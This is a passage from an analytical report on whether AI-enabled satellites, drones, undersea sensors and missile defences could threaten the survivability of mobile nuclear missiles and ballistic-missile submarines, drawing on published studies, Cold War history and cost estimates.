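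Governments have long tried to find each other's mobile missile launchers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) claimed that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in this search. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the task suits AI well. The United States probably has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It can also train software on public images of Chinese launchers, because China parades them through Beijing.

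*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled the use of satellites to track mobile launchers. MacDonald designed several fleets of radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, and simulated how often they would detect a moving launcher. He also modelled how the searcher's uncertainty about the launcher's position would grow, and how many nuclear weapons would be needed to cover the area where it might be. He found that tracking launchers would require at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, the launchers' owner could defeat the satellites with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

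An attacker would need many warheads to make up for even a short gap in coverage. A launcher that goes unseen for 20 minutes could be anywhere within 560 square kilometres, as in the earlier example. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within four kilometres, an attacker would need at least 12 warheads to cover that area. Doing this for all 132 of China's intercontinental launchers would take almost 1,600 warheads, nearly as many as the United States has deployed. If the gap lasted 40 minutes, the area would be four times as large, and the attacker would need more than 5,900 warheads, well above the whole American stockpile. These numbers would be lower in practice, because roads and mountains limit where a heavy truck can go.

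The owner of a mobile launcher can choose when to move it. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) describes a contest in which the defender moves its launchers only when no sensor is watching, so the attacker grows less and less certain of where they are. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that other scholars had underestimated how well launchers could survive because they assumed that crews would operate them badly. He concluded that crews could easily keep launchers safe at the time with simple changes in how they operated, and that technical countermeasures could protect launchers into the near future.

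Some countermeasures need very little technology. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could use decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers, or hang netting over roads. If a state had three convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker would have four times as many vehicles to track and strike. Winter-Levy added that driving launchers faster would help. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites, although this might start the war it feared.

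MacDonald's cost estimate is probably the weakest part of his argument about the future. He puts the cost of 50 or more satellites at a few hundred billion dollars, or billions for each. Fetter and Sankaran report that a modern commercial imaging satellite costs less than $5 million, compared with $200 million for a French one of the late 1980s, and that the cost of reaching orbit has fallen from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500. Radar needs more power than cameras do, so these prices don't apply directly to radar satellites. But a state with better AI might eventually afford hundreds of them, and countermeasures would then matter more than price.

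His research also concerns sensors in space, whereas a drone can look under trees and nets from the side. Fetter and Sankaran think that autonomous vehicles guided by small satellites could in principle identify, track and target launchers. A drone that stayed close to a launcher would remove the gaps that MacDonald's argument depends on. But it would have to be much larger than a mouse to keep up for hours, and it would be flying deep inside a country with modern air defences. Nets also physically block small drones, which is why both armies in Ukraine have hung them over roads.

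Mobile launchers are easier to find because they don't travel alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a launcher needs a guard force with its own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the missile crew. These groups have to talk to one another, and an enemy can listen in. It can also watch the vehicles with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or mobile phones. Crews also find it hard to practise with live missiles, so they might not carry out MacDonald's countermeasures well in a real crisis, even if the measures work in theory.

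Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could continuously track China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple precautions, though he thought the size of the American arsenal meant the missiles' survival wasn't guaranteed. American planners now have the same worry about their own launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, questions whether new US Army and Marine Corps missile launchers would survive against Chinese forces. Those launchers carry conventional missiles, and they are more exposed than a Russian regiment in a Siberian forest because they would operate near China.

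On this evidence, an alert state with a large territory can probably hide many of its launchers from satellites. It is less certain that it could hide them from drones already nearby, and that would depend mostly on whether the drones could reach the area and survive there.

### Drones that protect nuclear forces

Small drones have an advantage in defense because they can recharge at the base they guard, so the short flight time that rules out a trip across China matters little. A few dozen could patrol a fence, inspect approaching trucks and look for intruders. Others could travel with a launcher convoy to check the road ahead, or fly above decoys to make them look important. Serim (2025), in *Drone Technology and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that constant drone surveillance and quick responses could strengthen deterrence by making nuclear forces more likely to survive. She also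 warns that automated systems might misread signals in a crisis. She tests neither claim.

Kallenborn and Bleek suggested a more ambitious defence in War on the Rocks, in which 100,000 cheap drones would form a dome over an important target so that an incoming missile would probably hit one. For a dome protecting a silo, however, the chance of a collision would be only about 20 per cent. The dome would need a radius of about 250 metres to keep a typical modern warhead too far away to destroy the silo. Each drone would then have to cover about four square metres, but a warhead would hit a small drone only if it passed within about half a metre of the drone's centre. The drones would also need fresh batteries every half hour, and Kallenborn and Bleek weren't sure that such a light object would stop a warhead.

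The attacker also has the advantage of choosing the time and place, while the defender has to guard every base every day. In March 2025, more than 100 people from 30 American agencies took part in a war game about drone attacks on military sites. They found weaknesses in the response, and The Cipher Brief reports that unclear rules of engagement across nearly 500 installations were a major concern. Joey Gagnard, a former senior US Army warrant officer, told the publication that existing weapons can stop small-scale drone attacks but that the attacker would have a decisive advantage in a large-scale one.

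People who make this argument often point to the cost of shooting down drones. The US Army bought 690 Coyote interceptors at $130,000 each in the 2025 financial year, according to CSIS. An analyst quoted in Foreign Affairs put the price of a Ukrainian attack drone at $500. At those prices, an interceptor costs 260 times as much as a drone. Spending $130,000 to protect a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars is still a good bargain, as long as the defender doesn't run out of interceptors.

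Newer weapons may be cheaper to use. On 26 August 2025, the Leonidas microwave weapon disabled 49 small drones at once in a test at a National Guard base in Indiana. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that such weapons might be able to stop a true swarm. But they use a lot of energy, work only at short range and can damage friendly electronics. She wants other defences further out to thin the swarm first.

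Older methods may be enough to protect bombers from a repeat of Spider's Web. Solid shelters would stop most small drones, and inspections might stop the trucks that carry them. Moving the bombers, as Russia did in 2025, would make an attacker's plan outdated. These measures cost money, but they don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

Drones may therefore help whoever is hiding weapons more than whoever is hunting them, at least on land. Kallenborn and Bleek took a different view in 2019, before the war in Ukraine had tested any of this. They thought drone swarms would probably do more to defeat nuclear weapons than to deliver them, partly because swarms might intercept missiles and search the ocean for submarines. Searching the ocean poses different physical problems from searching on land.

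### How far swarming has come

In a drone swarm, the drones share information and adjust their behaviour to one another. The Cipher Brief reported in late 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer more than 100 times in combat, with three to eight drones at a time. The drones could reportedly coordinate an attack on Russian positions with little human help. This is the best public evidence that swarms work in war, but it involves very small groups over short distances.

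Tests have used more drones in easier conditions. Dozens of Chinese drones flew through a bamboo forest together in 2022, but nobody was shooting at them or jamming their signals. Hungarian researchers designed a group of 100 that flew without a central controller, using rules based on how birds flock. In January 2025, Sweden announced a programme that would let soldiers control 100 drones at once. Light shows have put more than 10,000 drones in the air, but those drones aren't a swarm because they follow routes a computer planned in advance.

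The number of drones may not be the main obstacle to a large swarm. If every drone had to exchange messages with every other, eight drones would need 28 links and a million would need about 500 billion. If each drone communicates only with its six nearest neighbours, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of drones. The Hungarian design shows that simple local rules can hold a group together.

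An enemy that fights back is a harder problem. Bendett told The Cipher Brief that the necessary parts existed but that nobody had yet combined them into a full swarm, and he asked whether one could adapt to changing battlefield conditions. Mike Studeman, a retired admiral who led US naval intelligence, thought that true swarms were probably "a bridge too far" for complex operations, though he and others expected them soon. The New York Times editorial board also predicted in December 2025 that autonomous drones would soon find and kill targets together without human oversight, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site.

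Progress could be quick, because better AI would help with these problems of recognition and coordination. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has said the United States could deploy swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027. A swarm that size would be a thousandth of the smallest number Aschenbrenner mentions, and its drones would be much larger than mice. By late 2026, no public demonstration had shown a swarm searching a large, defended area for days, finding hidden vehicles and reporting them reliably while an enemy tried to stop it.

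## Underwater drones and sensors against submarines

Seawater hides a submarine better than trees or netting hide a truck. Radar fades within centimetres of the surface and most radio within metres, and very little daylight gets below 200 metres. Sound travels much further, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a sound pulse and listens for the echo. The submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave.

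Sound in the sea bends towards water where it travels more slowly, and its speed depends on temperature, pressure and salt. A warm layer above a cold one can bend sound downwards and leave a region that almost none of it reaches. In the deep ocean, the same bending can trap low-frequency sound in a channel and carry it for thousands of kilometres. An underwater microphone may therefore detect a ship on the far side of an ocean but miss a submarine a few kilometres away.

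Measurements in *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) show how much underwater sound conditions vary. East of China's Hainan Island, a small change in direction can weaken sound by an extra 20 to 30 decibels, so 100 to 1,000 times less of it arrives. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Shipping has recently been making the Barents Sea, north of Russia, about ten times noisier every decade.

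Sound from a submarine in open water spreads in all directions, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. The greatest distance at which a listener can detect the submarine is therefore roughly proportional to √(S/N), where S is the power of the submarine's noise and N is the background noise. Making the submarine ten times quieter cuts that distance by a factor of about three and the area that each microphone covers by a factor of ten. A tenfold rise in background noise has the same effect, and a tenfold improvement in signal processing offsets either change.

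Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. In 2009 the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and its French counterpart Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic, and the French navy at first thought its submarine had struck a shipping container. Warming seas may make submarines even harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that climate change is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it examined.

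The search area is also enormous. Fetter and Sankaran note that an American submarine carrying missiles with a range of 10,000 kilometres could patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of the world's ocean, and still be able to hit Russia.

### From a first contact to a sinking

A navy detects a submarine when it notices a signal that might come from one. It then has to identify the source as a missile submarine and not a merchant ship, a whale, an attack submarine or a decoy. After that, it must track the submarine, keeping its estimated position up to date until a weapon arrives. Success at one stage can be of little use without the next. If a navy detects a submarine moving at five knots, about nine kilometres an hour, and then loses it for a day, the submarine could be anywhere within an area of 155,000 square kilometres.

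False alarms complicate every stage of the search. Stefanick explains that searching a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a faint signal is a target. Operators who make their software more sensitive miss fewer submarines but have to check more false contacts. Tracking software joins successive contacts into a path, and enough false contacts produce convincing paths for submarines that don't exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better AI can't recover information that the sensors never collected, though it might help engineers design sensors that collect more.

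A submarine's movement adds more uncertainty. Suppose a searcher needs time T to sweep an area once. The sweep would certainly find a stationary submarine, but a moving one can enter water that the searcher has already covered. If it moves at random, the chance of finding it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), so the search takes about 3T to reach a 95 per cent chance of success and about 4.6T to reach 99 per cent.

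An attack submarine that moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within five kilometres sweeps 100 square kilometres an hour. It would take 417 days to cover a million square kilometres once, and about three and a half years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one particular submarine. Twenty attack submarines could reach the same chance in about two months, if none of them wasted time on false contacts.

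An attack submarine already following its target can fire a torpedo within minutes. A long-range missile might take half an hour to arrive, and by then a submarine fleeing at 20 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 1,100 square kilometres. If each nuclear warhead sank any submarine within five kilometres, the attacker would need at least 14 to cover that area. In a disarming strike, the attacker would also have to sink every missile submarine at nearly the same time.

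### New ways to look

Most people who expect submarines to lose their protection think AI will combine many weak clues into a strong one, a method called data fusion. Asia Times reports a forecast by David Stupples, a British electronics professor, that such methods could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. Another Asia Times article compares the approach to weather forecasting, because AI would learn to predict where a submarine was going instead of only reacting to contacts.

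Data fusion can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two kinds of sensor each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, and the navy acts only when both report a target. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to one in a million. But if each sensor detects a real submarine 70 per cent of the time, both will detect it only 49 per cent of the time. A decoy that fools both sensors would also undo much of the benefit. Combining the raw data before deciding helps with faint signals, but it requires sending far more data through a network that an enemy can jam or cut.

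Chinese articles claim that a networked system of this kind could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out that it would need layers of connected active and passive sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds of the submarines it was hunting. Even if the claim were true, an attacker facing ten submarines at sea would have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one.

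The table gives published figures for the main methods. The laser figure comes from Pimpale, the radar and gravity figures from Fetter and Sankaran, and the others from Stefanick.

| Method | Published result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed by a ship | 1–6 km against a slow submarine, 3–49 km against a fast one | Chinese calculation for the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa |
| Large passive array on the seabed | 5–63 km slow, 50–90 km fast | Same calculation |
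| Active sonar | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | Yellow Sea; varies with season and depth |
| Magnetic sensor | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for new quantum sensors | Simple decoys could fool very sensitive versions |
| Electric-field sensor | Tens of metres | Natural noise drowns out the signal beyond that |
| Quantum gravity sensor | 200–300 m | Theoretical, for a sensor with no noise of its own |
| Radar satellite | Might see surface waves 10–20 cm high | Shallow, fast submarine whose location is already known |
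| Laser satellite | Down to 200 m below the surface | Clear weather |

The passive-sonar figures are predictions from a study by Chinese naval researchers, who modelled how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines. They show that a submarine is much harder to detect when it moves slowly. Two seabed arrays might cover the 250-kilometre-wide Miyako Strait if each could detect a submarine 63 kilometres away, but it would take 25 arrays if each had a range of five kilometres.

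Magnetic sensors measure the slight distortion that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so extending the range from one kilometre to six requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Quantum sensors may be that sensitive in a laboratory, but at sea the Earth's field fluctuates by far more than the signal, and Fetter and Sankaran think it would be difficult to cancel enough of this noise.

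Pimpale's plan relies more on satellites. He cites research showing that radar can, in certain conditions, detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and he expects a large constellation to watch the whole ocean day and night. But Fetter and Sankaran found that a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves. A satellite looking for a shallow, fast submarine would still have to focus on a small patch of sea, because its images are about ten times less sharp when it scans a large area. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow submarines. Crews can defeat this method by going deeper and slowing down, which they normally do on patrol.

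A laser could find even a stationary submarine, but the water is the main obstacle. Submarines' usual operating depths include 200 metres. If clear ocean water absorbs or scatters 3 per cent of the light in each metre, only about five millionths of it survives the trip down to that depth and back. Even less reaches a satellite hundreds of kilometres up, because the hull reflects only some of the light and most of that reflection misses the satellite. In murky coastal water that removes 10 per cent in each metre, less than one part in a billion billion survives the trip through the water. Clouds also cover about 70 per cent of the ocean at any given time. Lasers might therefore expose submarines occasionally in clear tropical water, but they would be poorly suited to monitoring the murky Yellow Sea.

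*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviewed quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection, that this improvement would be gradual, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The Hoover Institution is less sure. It judges that underwater drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, although all of them face substantial technical problems.

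### How many sensors an ocean would need

If sensors can detect submarines only at short range, a state might use a great many of them. To cover 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Canada, a navy would need about 127,000 fixed sensors that each detect everything within five kilometres, or 3.2 million with a one-kilometre radius. These figures assume that the areas covered do not overlap. Circles that do not overlap leave gaps, so complete coverage would take about a fifth more sensors.

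Cost alone may not rule out a sensor network against submarines. At an assumed $100,000 each, 127,000 sensors would cost $12.7 billion, about the price of one American aircraft carrier, and 3.2 million would cost about $320 billion. If AI made the sensors ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the larger network would cost about $32 billion, which the United States could afford.

Depth makes the problem harder. Much of the ocean is about four kilometres deep, and a submarine might be 200 metres below the surface. At that depth, a seabed sensor with a five-kilometre range would cover a circle with a radius of only about 3.2 kilometres, so the navy would need some 300,000 sensors. A sensor with a one-kilometre range would never detect the submarine. Sensors could float higher up, but currents would then move them and ships would find some.

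Sensors also need power. If each had a battery that lasted three months, crews would have to replace or recharge about 1,400 of the 127,000 every day. Cables could supply power and carry data, but linking each sensor to a neighbour about nine kilometres away would take about 1.1 million kilometres of cable, roughly three-quarters of the length of all telecommunications cables now on the seabed.

Without cables, the sensors would have to send most of their data by sound, which is slow and can be overheard by an enemy. A drone could instead surface to use a satellite link. If it did so every six hours, a submarine moving at five knots could be up to 56 kilometres from its last reported position before the next report, leaving an area of 9,700 square kilometres to search.

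The network would also produce many false alarms. If each of 127,000 sensors checked for a submarine once a minute and was wrong once in a million checks, the navy would get about 180 false alarms a day. With one error in 10,000 checks, it would get about 18,000.

The submarines' owner would also try to break the network. Disabling one row of about 110 sensors would open a lane nearly eight kilometres wide and 1,000 kilometres long. The hunters would notice the damage and could search the lane, so the owner would have reason to open several lanes and use only one. Interference with seabed equipment already happens in peacetime. Someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network in 2021, and Russia has specialised forces that could do the same.

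Mobile sensors would reduce the number needed but leave longer gaps between visits to each area. Fetter and Sankaran imagined a reliable quantum sensor with a range of five kilometres. Watching 300 million square kilometres of ocean continuously with such sensors would take millions of floating platforms. Scanning the same area once a day would take 10,000 aircraft, about as many as all the airliners in the air at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, about as many as all the ships at sea. A submarine moving at five knots would travel 220 kilometres between scans.

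Such sensors would be much more useful near a port or in a narrow strait, where a few dozen might cover the whole width. A navy could use them to learn which submarines were at sea, and follow each one from there.

### Drones that try to follow

Drones that follow a submarine from port without losing it do not need to search the ocean for it. In *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, Baker (2024) thinks that AI could eventually coordinate groups of cheap underwater drones to do this, and that American commanders should treat drones able to track their submarines as a question of "when" and not "if". She expects drones to gain new countermeasures faster than crewed submarines can, because drones cost less, dive deeper, stay out longer and suit more kinds of mission. In *Could unmanned underwater vehicles undermine nuclear deterrence?*, Mishra had similarly argued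 several years earlier that submarines would find it harder to escape drones that hunted in groups.

Both acknowledge that drones have trouble with energy and communication. Mishra cites Admiral Jonathan Greenert, a former head of the US Navy, who said that underwater drones' batteries lasted only a few hours. Some drones now run much longer, but only by moving slowly. In 2009 a research glider crossed the Atlantic in 221 days, averaging less than 1.5 kilometres an hour. A submarine on a quiet patrol moves about six times as fast.

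A larger battery would let a drone run for longer, but not for a whole patrol. Russia's Surrogat-V, a large underwater drone under development, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. If it could cover that distance at five knots, it would last about six days. British patrols now last 150 to 200 days, so an enemy would need 24 to 32 such drones to follow one submarine in relays. Each would have to find the submarine and take over without being heard. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. Such a drone may be possible, since Russia says it has tested a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, but a small reactor quiet enough for secret pursuit would be much harder to build.

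Passive sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound, so a lone drone has to manoeuvre to work out the submarine's distance. Over a long chase, it would need to be faster and more agile than the submarine. Several drones could compare directions instead, but they would have to send messages that the submarine's protectors might detect. Stefanick therefore thinks underwater drones are unlikely to be able to follow missile submarines reliably and secretly in the next decade or two.

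AI could let a drone recognise a submarine, predict its turns and decide what to do without asking for instructions. A drone that followed openly with active sonar would not need to stay quiet, though the submarine's navy could then attack or jam it. DARPA has funded a submarine-tracking project called SHARK and tested Manta Ray, a long-range underwater drone. The US Navy has tested small quadcopters that float on the sea, listen, and then fly to a new place. Fetter and Sankaran think such drones could greatly improve American tracking when combined with quantum sensors and machine learning, but nobody has publicly shown this working in operation.

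### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The best evidence that missile submarines can be vulnerable comes from the Cold War. The Soviet Yankee-class submarines of the late 1960s carried missiles with a range of only about 2,400 kilometres, so they had to cross the Atlantic or the Pacific to threaten most American cities. They were also noisy, and the United States could detect them from far away with SOSUS, a system of long lines of microphones on the seabed, and direct aircraft and attack submarines towards them. In 1969 the attack submarine USS Lapon followed a Yankee for 47 days.

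Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence against Soviet submarines and mobile missiles worked much better than most scholars had assumed. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, went further in an interview that Stefanick quotes, saying that the Americans could count the Soviet missile submarines and knew the position of every one, and that an American attack submarine followed each boat that left harbour. He was praising his own service, and nobody ever tested whether it could sink them all at once. But his account shows that at least one senior commander thought he could threaten most of that force at short notice.

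From the 1970s, the Soviet Union responded by arming new submarines with missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. It also learned how easily the Americans were following its submarines, partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. Its later submarines were much quieter. The US Navy answered in 1986 with a public strategy of sending attack submarines into those protected waters in wartime.

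American submarines had the advantage because they were much quieter than the other side's and could follow them without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China. It also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

### Protected home waters

Russia and China now keep most of their missile submarines in "bastions", seas that their own forces can defend. An enemy attack submarine that enters a bastion has to search for its target while avoiding mines and detection by aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. American surface ships and patrol aircraft would have trouble operating there at all.

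If both searches are random, the defender finds the intruder first with probability a/(a + b), where a is the rate at which the defender's sensors find intruders and b is the rate at which an intruder finds a missile submarine. If the defender would take 10 days on average and the intruder 40, then a is 0.1 per day, b is 0.025 per day, and the defender finds the intruder first 80 per cent of the time. The defender can improve its odds by adding sensors, even without knowing where the intruder is or whether there is one. A missile submarine can also deliberately pass over a friendly sensor to expose anything following it, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

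Decoys prolong the search, which gives the defender's sensors more time to work. A drone can play a recording of a real submarine, and over long distances shallow water removes the high frequencies that would help a listener tell the two apart. Russia's Surrogat-V is meant to imitate a submarine in this way. Fetter and Sankaran suggest releasing hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each missile submarine.

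Both countries are building surveillance networks in these waters. Russia's Harmony system uses sensors on the Arctic seabed, and in 2017 China announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on a network in the South and East China Seas. Clark and Walton, analysts at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warn that such defences are eroding the ability of American attack submarines to reach their targets. In the congressional testimony *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) called China's build-up arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

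Defending a bastion ties down ships and aircraft that a navy may want elsewhere, and it gives the enemy a rough idea of where to look. The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square kilometres, less than 0.5 per cent of the area open to an American submarine. If the defender lost control of the air and the sea surface, an attacker could bring in many more sensors.

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond, because navies can use new technology more quickly and cheaply near home than in a distant rival's waters. The argument is strong as long as the rivals have similar technology. He expects sensors and data processing to improve in parallel in the United States and its allies and in Russia and China, but a large American lead in AI would make that expectation wrong. The defender would still know its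 own submarines and be closer to its own ports, but it might be relying on old sensors to detect attackers that it couldn't hear.

### Which navies are most exposed

The five navies differ greatly in how many submarines they have at sea and where those submarines can go. The British and French governments don't publish their patrol areas, but the 2009 collision shows that both have used the Atlantic.

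| State | Patrol areas | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Atlantic and Pacific | Very quiet submarines, a huge area and several at sea | Submarines must leave from two known bases |
| Britain | Atlantic, at least in part | Quiet submarines and open ocean | Often one at sea, one base and no other nuclear weapons |
| France | Atlantic, at least in part | Quiet submarines and open ocean | Often one at sea and one base; aircraft provide some backup |
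| Russia | Barents and Kara Seas; Sea of Okhotsk and waters near Kamchatka | Newer, quieter submarines and defended home waters | Bases near American allies |
| China | South China and Yellow Seas, perhaps other nearby waters | Defended home waters and difficult sonar conditions | Noisier submarines; exits to the Pacific pass American and Japanese sensors |

American submarines are the safest, because an enemy would have to find several very quiet boats in two oceans without friendly bases nearby. Stefanick expects this to remain impractical. The United States will also depend on these submarines more than before. The Naval Submarine League, an American association of submarine supporters, says they will soon carry nearly 70 per cent of the country's strategic nuclear deterrent.

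British and French submarines are also hard to find, but each country has much less margin for error, a problem Baker raises for Britain in particular. An enemy with a 30 per cent chance of tracking any given submarine would have the same chance of tracking the only British boat on patrol. Its chance of tracking all of eight American boats would be about one in 15,000 if its successes were independent, but much higher if it had a new method that worked against every submarine.

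Russia's newest submarines are much harder to follow than their Soviet predecessors. A US general said in 2021 that the quietness of Russia's latest attack submarines was "nearly on par with ours", and US naval intelligence had earlier judged that the new Borei missile submarines would be only slightly noisier than those attack submarines. Russia also has missiles in silos and on mobile launchers, so an enemy that sank every submarine would still face most of its missiles.

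China's submarines are probably the most exposed of the five, though how exposed is uncertain. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's Jin-class missile submarines as noisier than Russian attack submarines from the end of the Cold War. Chinese sources claimed around then that the class was as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, and say later versions are even quieter. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer who has long warned about China's navy, told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding the submarines when a crisis began. The US Defense Department has since assessed that China's newer JL-3 missile can reach the continental United States from waters near China, so the submarines no longer have to risk the narrow exits to the Pacific.

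### If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster

These comparisons describe technology that improves at roughly its present pace. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class submarines, at a cost of more than $97 billion, and expects to use them until about 2080. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing would be 50 years ahead of the level planners would have expected when the class retired.

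Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't predict whether or when it will happen. The conclusion would hold even with a smaller speed-up than tenfold. If progress became k times faster in 2030, sensing would reach the level expected for 2080 after 50/k years. That would be 2035 at ten times the present speed, 2040 at five times, and 2055 at twice, when these submarines would still be in the middle of their service.

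Pruet had made a related argument while at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). The paper contrasts the speed of AI-assisted science with the Columbia programme, which began building its first submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. For example, accuracy in predicting the structures of the most complex proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved a few years later. Generous, Cook and Pruet think it may be impossible to modify existing weapons fast enough to keep up with such advances, and suggest that the United States develop many different means of retaliation.

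A navy can replace a drone's software overnight and its sensors within a few years, but it can't do much to change the shape or reactor of a submarine it has already built. It can still add better coatings, decoys, escort drones and sonar, and AI would speed up work on those too.

Protein folding is a weak guide to how fast undersea sensing might improve. Protein researchers had a large public database of known structures to learn from, and proteins don't change in response to attempts to predict their structure. Generous and colleagues list the identification of undersea vehicles among the problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. That may be true for a method that sorts existing recordings. But to know whether it could find a rival's submarines in wartime, a navy would have to test the method at sea against submarines whose crews were trying to hide, and the rival would be unlikely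 to take part in such tests.

A century of progress would also have to overcome ocean noise. By the rough formula for sound, a passive sensor would have to become a hundred times better at picking a submarine out of the background to extend its range from five kilometres to 50. That would cut the number of sensors needed to cover 10 million square kilometres from 127,000 to about 1,300, which a rich country could certainly build and maintain. If rival engineers then made their submarines ten times quieter, the number would rise to about 13,000. But some submarines are already quieter than the sea around them, and Stefanick points out that further quieting eventually brings little practical benefit. A navy that had reached that point would have to rely more on decoys, jamming and attacks on the sensors.

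## Missile defence and nuclear command networks

An attacker that couldn't find every submarine and mobile launcher might still escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles that survived its first strike, or by stopping the launch order from reaching their crews.

### From launch to interception

A missile fired from Russia or China takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, and radars then track it through space. Computers predict its path, and the defender fires an interceptor that destroys its target by crashing into it. The defender can attempt an interception in any of three phases of the flight.

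| Phase | Approximate length | Advantage for the defender | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The missile is hot, and its warheads and decoys are still on board | An interceptor has to be close already |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 minutes | There is time to track it and fire more than once | Decoys travel alongside the warheads |
| Terminal, falling through the atmosphere | A minute or less | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Each battery protects only a small area |

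Decoys work in midcourse because space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender has to tell them apart by small differences in heat, movement and radar reflection.

The 44 American interceptors now in service are designed to hit warheads in midcourse, and each has an estimated 55 per cent chance of success. If the United States fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, it would stop each warhead about 96 per cent of the time. It could then engage only 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all of them. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would be enough for only one warhead and its decoys, with four left over.

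AI could help most with this part of the problem. Software that combined data from many sensors and picked out every warhead would let the United States engage 11 again. To stop a twelfth, it would need more interceptors, or more reliable ones so that it could fire fewer at each warhead. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might also predict a missile's path sooner and help engineers design lighter, more agile interceptors. But he said the software would have to learn from data on enemy decoys, which rivals hide. A rival that knew the United States was watching could even alter its missile tests to make that data misleading.

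Winter-Levy recommended a paper by Laura Grego on this contest between attack and defence. Grego is a physicist known for her work on missile defence at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Winter-Levy himself thought attackers keep large advantages. They can fire from unexpected directions, send many missiles at once, use hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre in flight, or attack the defences first. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

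### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

President Trump ordered a national missile shield in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. The plan would connect existing land and sea defences and add interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during the boost phase. The government has not published a design. "There is no architecture," Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026).

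The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, priced a system of its own that would meet the goals in Trump's order. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the total at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Orbital interceptors account for $743 billion of that, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. These interceptors could engage ten intercontinental missiles at once.

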